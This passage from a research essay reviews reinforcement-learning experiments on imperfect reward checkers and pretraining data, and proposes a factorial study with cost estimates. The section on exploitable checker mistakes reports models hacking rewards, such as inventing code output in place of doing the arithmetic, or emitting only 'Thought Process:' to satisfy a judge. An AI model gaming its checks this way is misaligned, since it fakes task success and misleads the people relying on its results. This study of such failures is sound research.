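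The ratings also need to be tested against new results. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink developed their rubric with reinforcement-learning experts, who presumably knew that AI was good at programming, and the rubric uses compiling code as its example of a task whose result can be verified with certainty. Two other AI models gave occupations almost the same ratings (correlations of 0.971 and 0.965), but all three may reflect the same opinions in their training text. The researchers name validation against actual automation as a next step.

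Researchers can guard against this circularity by registering their predictions in a dated, unchangeable statement before anyone knows the scores. They would specify the sampled tasks, the boundaries between domains, the rating of each task and the analysis, along with the result that would count against each explanation. Nobody could then redraw a domain or raise its verification rating after learning that AI does well there.

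The verification account might predict that the next models will do better at power plant operators' digital tasks than at editors' work, while the data account predicts the opposite. Suppose the verification account gives each such prediction a 70% chance of coming true, and a rival account gives it 50%. If 14 of 20 independent predictions come true, the odds in favour of the verification account rise by a factor of

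(0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶ ≈ 5.2.

Someone who started out thinking the two accounts equally likely would now put the verification account at about 84%.

Developers could spoil the test by training on the chosen tasks, so researchers would have to keep the tasks private until they had tested the models. Even then, a published index of which jobs suit reinforcement learning could guide developers' spending. If AI then improved most in the highly rated jobs, the cause might be that the work is easy to check or that developers invested more in it, and analysts would need the effort record to tell which.

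## What training experiments have shown so far

An analyst who studies past releases has to estimate how good a model would have been if one cause had been different. Researchers who train their own models can change that cause directly. They start several runs from the same model, with the same tasks and compute, and vary one thing, such as how often the checker makes a mistake. If the resulting models differ greatly in capability, either that difference in training or chance is responsible.

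In most of these experiments, researchers make the checker less accurate in mathematics or programming, where they have an exact check for comparison. In others, a second model grades the work, or researchers remove text about a subject from the pretraining data.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

A checker can pass a bad answer (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). As before, let s be the chance that it passes a good answer and f the chance that it passes a bad one. Good answers then earn an average reward of s, and bad ones f. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average, so the strength of the learning signal depends on

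J = s − f.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that tosses a coin. In the earlier invented example, J is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 for the programming tests and 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for the strict consulting graders. If all these errors were random, a model would learn slightly more from each consulting verdict than from each test run, though the verdicts would cost far more.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes a theory by Ali Rad and colleagues in which learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Rad's group tested the theory on programming problems by reversing some of the test results. With a perfect checker, the model scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so the kind of error mattered as well as J.

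Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an exact answer check. They then repeated the run with the same model, problems and settings, but reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of the problems. With correct rewards, the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of the training problems (J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), the peak was still 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

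An error rate that one model tolerates can make another collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when grading was reversed on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Lv's group attributes this to Llama's weaker reasoning after pretraining.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment in programming. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and scored it on 90 others with the real tests. In some runs, they sometimes reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at a training problem. The average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0 from the run without reversals at every error rate from 5% to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse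 to 1.8 points better, so a small loss is possible.

Reversing a whole group of attempts turns the update the model receives from that group into its exact opposite. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the correct one. At 20%, the average update has 60% of its normal strength and still points the right way, which explains why these reversals do so little harm. When the researchers instead reversed single attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for reversing whole groups at the same rate. They did at most a few runs of each kind, but the comparison suggests that the error rate alone doesn't determine the damage.

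### Mistakes that a model can exploit

These errors are redrawn at random each time the model attempts a problem, so they average out. A real checker with a blind spot repeats the same mistake, and a model can learn to exploit that mistake.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do long sums with decimals. They changed only the rule that marked the answers, then tested every model on 500 new sums with a correct marking rule.

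| The checker's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
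| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When rewarded for using "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, then mostly worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every attempt passed, the reward no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones, and improvement stopped. When rewarded for using "python", they learned to write a snippet of code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

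The researchers explain the difference by two quantities measurable before training, which are how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern and whether attempts that contain it are better or worse than average. They tested this on OLMo3-7B with three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the model's first attempts, and those attempts were worse than average. After training that rewarded the phrase, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering and got about 2% of sums right. Attempts containing "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but they made up only 5.9% of first attempts. The model stopped using that phrase and got 89% of sums right.

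The checker's overall error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models turned out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. Mistakenly rejecting correct answers did much less damage than mistakenly accepting wrong ones. Even when the checker failed every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

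The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning. By the end of training, 94.26% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Ordinary software tests may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a newer set of about 105 per problem. Each set was used in five runs, with the same model, problems, compute and random seeds. Many wrong programs passed the original tests, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

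About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but the model did not write more of these programs as training went on, so the bugs look like ordinary mistakes it had been making from the start. The main result held in two other model families. Zhang's experiment therefore supports the limited causal claim that better tests did little to improve a small model's coding ability over 400 steps. A more capable model might find flaws in the tests that these models did not.

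Wei's condition that a check should have little noise therefore covers two kinds of error. Random noise mostly slows learning, but mistakes that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it, even if they are rare at first.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve when its rewards were unrelated to its answers. They used randomly assigned rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for the same training with correct rewards.

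Random rewards serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Without them, an analyst would credit the checker with all 29.1 points, when correct checking accounts for the 7.7-point difference, or about a quarter of the gain. The result did not hold for every model, since Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 improved little with random rewards or got worse.

Critics suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the test, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes its gains from random-reward training mainly to this contamination. In the paper's central check, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Random-reward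 training may therefore have helped the model recall memorised answers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports part of this account. It reports signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, which the paper treats as uncontaminated, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. A little of the gain may therefore come from something other than memorisation or checking.

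Others look for the cause in the training algorithm, which limits, or "clips", how much a model can change in one update. Shao's group suggested that clipping makes a model favour what it already tends to do, which for this Qwen model is reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, its researchers found that the bias from clipping was too small to teach a model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family improved. The researchers argue that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are, which helps if the model is already strong. They also believe that their training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen could still have seen the test problems, and their paper cites Qwen's developers as acknowledging this possibility.

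In a more recent experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of later training. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one taken after training on mostly web data and the other after training on a curated, more task-focused mixture. Both then learned from the same saved answers with the same random rewards, but their results still differed. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves, and so probably from pretraining.

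Shao's group had also trained on answer keys full of wrong answers and reported large gains. Zhu and Kang reexamined that data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these, which left 12,769 problems, and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two groups of newer mathematics contests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

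The 9-point loss is close to the 7.7-point advantage of correct rewards over random ones. Both are estimates of how much correct checking adds for this model, and both are much smaller than the total gain from training.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 questions from a public collection, each of which a model must translate into a database query, and found mistakes in 372 of the reference answers. One person proposed each correction and another verified it. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This experiment changed only the answer key, so it supports the claim that expert labour spent on answer keys raises capability.

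### Graders for work without an exact check

The most direct test of the verification account keeps the domain the same but replaces an exact checker with a judgement. Plesner and colleagues did this in programming by having a second model read the program and predict which tests it would pass, instead of running the tests.

| Grader during training | Best score on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 48.7 |
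| Real tests | 90.0 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4 |

Training with the larger judge produced 93% of the gain from training with real tests, and training with the smaller one produced 53%. Qwen3-8B had the same pretraining and practised on the same problems each time, so the difference must come from the grader or from chance, since the researchers ran each judge only once. This suggests that a good enough judge can stand in for an exact check. But these judges could read the tests, which specified exactly what a correct program had to do, whereas a model that grades legal drafts has no such specification.

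Lv and colleagues studied open-ended requests for help. They trained three graders that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the best grader beat the one trained with the 75% grader by a net margin of only four percentage points, but clearly beat the one trained with the 65% grader. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite used judges that had a reference answer. Judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. No single accuracy threshold fits both results. The tasks differed, and 75% agreement on which of two helpful answers people prefer may be more useful for training than 75% accuracy on whether an answer is right.

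In many domains, developers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies one at a time. The rubric's quality affects what the model learns. In an experiment by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, models trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, while models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0. Somebody has to produce good reference answers first, and this is one way that training effort makes a domain easier to check.

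A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Another group trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges comparing whole answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The model had apparently learned to meet the rubric's criteria but lost some quality that they didn't cover.

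Gains in open-ended domains are harder to interpret than gains in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached an 89.6% win rate in a creative writing test after training with a judge that reasons before it decides. The same kind of answers had fooled both the judge used in training and the judge that scored the test.

Some methods need only a reference answer and no checker. One, RLPR, rewards the model according to the probability it assigns to the words of the reference answer after its own reasoning. On general questions, this reward separated answers people had marked right from those they had marked wrong with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model acting as judge scored 0.69. Reinforcement learning can therefore be used in domains where people can write a good answer but can't easily compare two different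 wordings of it.

Evidence from specialist subjects is still limited. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and its best score on 198 others rose from 54.0% to 60.0%. With 30% of rewards reversed, it reached 60.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points because the test had only 198 questions, so the experiment can't show whether the accuracy of the rewards mattered.

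### Removing text from pretraining

Researchers can test the data account by removing a subject's text and training the model again. This is expensive because pretraining has to start from the beginning, so researchers have run far fewer of these experiments.

Early work mostly measured knowledge of facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. On questions with few, the model did badly both times. The same researchers had found a correlation across questions between the number of relevant documents and accuracy, and this experiment gave evidence that the relationship is causal.

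Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models, some of them without one type of source, such as books or academic papers. Sources about a subject helped on tests of that subject, but sometimes less than a broad range of web text did. Counting only documents about law may therefore understate how much of the training text helps a model with law.

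*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared small models pretrained on text alone with models whose data included code. The best mixture of text and code improved performance on code twelvefold and reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2%.

Safety research on removing dangerous knowledge from models also tests the data account. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text useful for making biological weapons. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

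Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year. It removed text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and accuracy on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on other subjects did not change significantly. Both experiments used small models. Their results probably differ partly because one filter removed its subject more thoroughly than the other.

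These results support a causal effect of training text on a model's factual knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about its skills. Although the filtered models lacked facts about pathogens, they could still reason about pathogens from a textbook. The lead in mathematics and programming is largely a lead in skill. Nobody appears to have removed, for example, half the legal text and half the code from the same collection and compared how much each ability fell.

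### Unevenness in a task with known parts

All these experiments measure how a change affects a score. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) instead builds a task whose intermediate steps are all known, to see where unevenness arises.

A network receives a series of boards. Each board has four records, and each record puts one of six weights into one of five slots. The lower step is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper step uses only the first slot, whose total is low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board's first-slot total is low with probability ½ and high with probability ¼. When it is on, these probabilities are swapped. The network must predict those probabilities from the records.

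There are 24,435 possible sets of slot totals, so Tsiokos could test all of them. He trained networks of about 40,000 parameters to make the final prediction, with three runs for each version. The training did not specify the slot totals. He then used a simple classifier to try to read the totals from each network's internal state. After training, the classifier recovered the first slot's total on 97–98% of boards. It recovered each of the others on 5–10%, down from 24–37% before training. When he changed the task so that any slot might matter, it recovered all five on 88–95% of boards.

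The average prediction error was tiny, but on some histories he constructed, the probabilities were off by about 0.25, which is the error the network makes if it has the switch in the wrong position. In a later version he looked for boards whose category the network had misread, and found 58, 328 and 87 in the three runs. Nearly all lay close to the cutoffs between low, neutral and high, in a band that holds only about 4% of the boards.

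Several comparisons changed one thing at a time:

- **Feeding the totals into the prediction.** Some networks had learned to output the slot totals but did not use that output when predicting. Connecting the two reduced misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 in the three runs to 117, 43 and 39.
- **Changing the format.** With exact totals supplied as separate on-off inputs, the networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals supplied as plain numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
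- **Training only on the prediction.** Tsiokos started from a network that computed every total correctly. On a sample of 128 boards, a single training update reduced the number with all totals correct to 13, 2 and 11.
- **Removing randomness from the targets.** Training on the exact probabilities instead of one random outcome reduced misread boards from 58 and 328 to 2 and 1 in two runs, but raised them from 87 to 149 in the third.

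In the first two comparisons, the networks trained on the same boards and received the same feedback on their predictions, so gaps in coverage, which cause jaggedness in Gans's model, can't explain the differences. How a partial result reaches the final answer also matters. But Tsiokos studied unevenness between inputs to one small task, and a gap between mathematics and consulting may have quite different causes. His networks also still failed in ways he could not explain.

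### Where the results agree and conflict

Together, the experiments show that neither pretraining data nor the checker alone can explain uneven capability. After identical pretraining, Qwen3-8B learned much less Python from a weak judge than from real tests, so data can't be the whole explanation. On the same mathematics problems, Llama collapsed when trained with reversed rewards that Qwen tolerated, so the checker can't be the whole explanation either.

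Training experiments don't show how much of the gap between domains each cause explains. Researchers have mostly varied how reliable a check is, which is only one of Wei's five properties, and have hardly varied its speed or cost. Every run gets about the same number of attempts, so the results don't measure the benefit of the extra attempts that a cheap check allows. That benefit may be the main advantage of mathematics and programming.

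The experiments also fix the budget, so they estimate the direct effect of checking and leave out any investment that easy checking attracts. Most start with a domain that has an exact check and make the check worse. Giving a domain such as legal drafting its first good checker might help less than these experiments suggest, because the models may rarely produce work good enough to reward.

The experiments conflict most clearly on the effects of noise. Reversing 40% of rewards lowered the peak score of Lv's model by about four points, while Zhu and Kang found that making even 10% of the answer key wrong lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five benchmarks, with losses growing steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. These findings can both be true if random errors average out and a wrong answer key penalises the right answer every time. Persistent errors did no measurable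 harm in Zhang's work but destroyed the model's ability in Egashira's, which fits the idea that an error does serious damage only if the model can exploit it. However, that idea comes from experiments on small models. Frontier models are better at finding flaws, and Anthropic's discovery of checkers that a model could fool suggests that its developers face the harmful kind of error.

The dispute over random rewards is unresolved and affects more than one paper. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train one with more than 32 billion parameters. If Qwen models have memorised popular mathematics tests, or are unusually easy to improve, the results of most of these studies are distorted in the same way.

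Experiments that change one factor at a time also don't show how the factors work together. The effect of a better checker seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining, but almost all of these experiments vary only one of the two.

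## Designing an experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment varies several factors in every combination, so researchers can estimate each effect and also see how it depends on the others.

The proposed experiment varies three factors, each at two levels: the quality of the checker, the amount of text about the domain in pretraining, and the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The researchers run each of the eight combinations in six domains, with five random seeds per domain, for a total of 240 runs. Every run starts from the same base model, so differences in model design or earlier training can't explain the results.

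### Inventing the domains

The experiment needs invented domains, because researchers cannot make legal text scarce for a model that has already read a lot of it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic problems from a network of linked quantities and presented the same network in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Every intermediate step was known, and each stage of training used a separate set of problems.

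The six domains could be a small programming language, a tax code, a board game, a set of contract rules, a fault-finding manual for an imaginary machine and a scheduling system. Six settings for the same arithmetic would be too similar, because practice in one would improve all of them. A program works out the right answer to every problem, and the researchers adjust the difficulty until the base model solves about the same share of problems in each domain. They can then make answers in the contract domain easy or hard to check, which nobody can do with real contracts.

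### Changing one factor without moving the others

| Factor | Low level | High level | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker quality | Also passes wrong answers that contain certain common mistakes | Passes only right answers | Problems, number of attempts, time per check |
| Pretraining data | 1% of the text is about the domain | 5% | Total amount of text |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 64 GPU-hours | 256 GPU-hours | Problems, checker, attempts per problem at each step |

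(A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that run AI training.)

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), AI judges tend to credit wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. The poor checker in this experiment imitates an AI judge because developers would probably use one for legal drafting. A real judge would be slower than an exact check, so using one would change both speed and quality. The researchers therefore use the exact check and add a rule that overrides it for certain mistakes. They grade every finished model on new problems with the original exact check.

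This leaves out the speed and cost of checking, but the compute factor covers the extra attempts that a cheap check allows.

To set the data factor, the researchers continue pretraining the base model on 10 billion tokens and replace any missing domain text with ordinary web text. The low level of domain text can't be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in a new setting failed when the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining text, but worked even on the hardest problems at 1%. At 0.1%, the experiment would mostly confirm that a model that never succeeds can't learn from a checker.

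One pretraining run can cover all six domains. In one mixture, three domains get 5% of the text and three get 1%, and a second mixture swaps these shares. Pretraining five times on each mixture produces ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and 24 reinforcement-learning runs start from each checkpoint.

The researchers also have to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes running each stage after pretraining several times to find good settings. If the researchers tuned only for the good checker, the poor one would look worse than it is. Each of the eight combinations should get the same number of tuning runs, in a seventh domain that doesn't count towards the results.

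### Testing the domains that received no practice

Each run trains the model in one domain, and the researchers then test it in all six, using the other five scores to measure transfer. The right baseline for each score is the model's score in the same domain before reinforcement learning, because transfer narrows the gap between trained and untrained domains.

Earlier studies disagree about which domains help others most, so their results can't be used to correct for transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four domains and finds that mathematics helps the others most. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers six and finds that mathematics is among the least helpful. In that study, training on tables raised the model's score on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount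 of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning how to present an answer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), rewards jumped at the start of training because models quickly learned the required format, which earned part of the reward. A few extra runs that reward only the format would measure this effect.

### How precise 240 runs would be

Each factor is high in 120 runs and low in the other 120. Its main effect is the difference between the two averages. If a run's score has a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/120, so the difference has a variance of σ²/60. With N runs in total, the standard error is

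2σ/√N.

If σ is 5 points, the standard error of each main effect is 10/√240, or about 0.65 points. The 40 runs in a single domain would give 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 1.8 points across all the domains, or 4.4 points in one domain. Because every run helps to estimate all three effects, the standard error across all the domains is smaller than the 1.1 points that three separate experiments of 80 runs each would give.

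The σ of 5 points comes from Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs. He calculates that detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 99. Other researchers mostly report less variation. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve small language models, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model learning to program and less than 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. If σ were 2, 40 runs would be about as precise as 240 runs with a σ of 5.

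Sharing checkpoints makes the estimate of the data effect less precise, because chance variation in one pretraining run affects all 24 runs that start from its checkpoint. If a fifth of the variance comes from how well a checkpoint happened to learn each domain, the standard error is 0.82 points for the data effect and 0.58 for the other two.

### Six domains are still six domains

The 0.65 describes the average effect in these six domains. A developer wondering about a seventh domain also needs to know how much the effect varies between domains. If that variation has a standard deviation of τ and there are k domains, the standard error for domains in general is

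√(τ²/k + 4σ²/N).

If τ is 4 points, the standard error is √(16/6 + 100/240), or about 1.8 points. Because the researchers must estimate the variation between domains from only six of them, the 95% interval is about 4.5 points either side. It would be 1.3 points either side if the conclusion covered only those six. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error to 1.6 points.

Using 30 domains, with one run of each combination in each, still takes 240 runs but shrinks the interval to about 2 points either side. The obstacle is the work of inventing 30 domains. The interval would apply only to domains like the invented ones, and no formula extends it from an imaginary tax code to real tax law.

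### What different results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The good checker helps equally in every combination | Reliable checking has an effect of its own |
| The good checker helps much more with a large budget | Checking and compute reinforce each other |
| The gap between checkers closes with a large budget | A poor checker slows learning, and developers can pay to overcome it |
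| The good checker helps only when domain text is plentiful | The model has to succeed sometimes before checking can help |
| Only domain text matters | The data account is right for these domains |
| Domains improve by different amounts in the same combination | Something outside the three factors matters |

In the theory that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) present in *Rate or Fate?*, a checker's random mistakes don't lower the accuracy that training finally reaches, provided the checker does better than chance. The gap should therefore close if the mistakes are random. But the poor checker in this experiment repeats its mistakes, so a larger budget might instead give the model more time to exploit them. The same measurement would show which happens.

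Measuring interactions also tests whether the factors multiply, as in Karpathy's formula, or add. Suppose a model scores 20 with a poor checker and little domain text, 30 if only the checker improves and 40 if only the text increases. If the effects add, the better checker raises the score by 10 points however much text there is, so the model will score 50 when both change. If they multiply, the better checker raises the score by 10 points when text is scarce but 20 when text is plentiful, so the model will score 20 × 1.5 × 2 = 60.

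The standard error of that difference between two effects is 4σ/√N, or about 1.3 points, which is twice the standard error of a main effect. The experiment would easily detect a 10-point interaction but would often miss a 2-point one.

A third possibility is that effects add in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), since scores can't exceed 100. In the example, the model would then score about 53. This pattern is harder to tell apart from addition. Near the ceiling every effect shrinks, so all three patterns become impossible to distinguish. The researchers should therefore choose problems hard enough that even the best models fail a fair share of them.

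There is already evidence that pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute increase each other's effect. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on chess. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised scores more in models that had seen more pretraining data, and a language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics. The pattern did not hold on easy chess puzzles as strong models neared the maximum score. Neither the chess nor the mathematics experiment varied the quality of the checker.

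Researchers can't rank the causes of today's uneven profile by the sizes of the three effects, because each size depends on the levels chosen. If real developers have a hundred times as much text about programming as about some other domain, comparing 1% with 5% will make data look less important than it is. To apply the results to real domains, researchers would need to know how those domains differ in text, checkers and compute, and they can't compare compute without an effort record.

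### Cost

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 240 reinforcement-learning runs | A model with 8 billion parameters, at $2 per GPU-hour | $77,000 |
| Tuning and failed runs | Twice the compute of the main runs | $154,000 |
| Ten continued pretraining runs | 10 billion tokens each | $16,000 |
| Staff | Four people for six months, at $200,000 a year each | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $650,000** |

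The figure of 64 GPU-hours for a short run comes from Plesner and colleagues, who used that much for an 8-billion-parameter model. The pretraining cost comes from *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which estimates that pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. An 8-billion-parameter model costs about twice as much per token. The tuning and staff figures are guesses.

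The compute needed per run is the most uncertain of the published figures. Yin and colleagues needed 20 to 27 GPU-hours per run, while *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If a short run took 288 GPU-hours and a long one took four times that, the experiment would cost about $1.5 million.

Continuing to pretrain an existing model saves money but weakens the experiment. The base model has read a lot of real code, so it may learn an invented programming language more easily than an invented tax code. The researchers could avoid this by pretraining ten smaller models from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 GPU-hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, ten of these would cost about $86,000. But a model that small may be too weak to learn some of the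 domains.

### Whether the results would hold for frontier models

Some results of reinforcement learning carry over from shorter runs to longer ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the score at 100,000. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model will learn.

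The same work gives reasons for caution. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot. Models trained on smaller batches of problems, for instance, learned faster at first but levelled off lower. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses a computer game called Craftax, argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments. These studies also predict the score of one training method, which is easier than predicting how a checker's effect changes with scale.

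This experiment would be much smaller than the training of real reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which is about 390 times the large budget here. Researchers could repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and look for a trend. Suppose the good checker's advantage over the poor one is 12 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 9 for one with 4 billion and 6 for one with 16 billion. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through these points would reach zero at 256 billion, but researchers couldn't be confident that the trend would continue that far. Larger models may also exploit the poor checker more, which would increase the good checker's advantage.

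Compute also can't replace staff attention. When a developer cares about a domain, its engineers read failed attempts, repair the checker, write new problems and start again. The experiment's fixed method rules this out. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra practice, and may miss much of what companies gain from working on a domain for a year.

The researchers could include some of that work as a fourth factor by choosing half the domains at random and giving an engineer 40 hours to improve the training environments in each. But engineers differ in skill and learn from one domain to the next. AI agents would be easier to standardise, though they aren't yet reliable substitutes. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the models that Claude Code trained scored higher on average than the starting model on code (70.5 against 65.0) but lower on mathematics (58.7 against 65.3).

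### A lottery inside a large developer

Only a developer can run an experiment on a frontier model, and it is unlikely to train 240 such models. But a developer adds groups of training environments to a single run over time, and could randomize their order.

Suppose a company has 24 groups of environments ready for its next model, with an equal compute budget for each. It randomly picks 12 groups to use in the first half of reinforcement learning and saves the other 12 for the second half. At the midpoint, it tests the model on new tasks from all 24 groups. Because the order is random, neither past success nor the company's forecasts can explain a larger gain in the early groups. If gains vary between groups with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference in average gain between early and late groups has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

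This lottery estimates the effect of training effort. To learn about the effect of checking, the company could take its faulty checkers, which it would want to fix anyway, and fix them in random order. Halfway through, it could compare the environments whose checkers had been fixed with those still waiting.

The main scientific difficulty is that training on the early coding environments may also improve performance on coding tasks that haven't yet been used in training. To limit this, the company could assign whole domains to each half, but then it might have six units to compare instead of 24.

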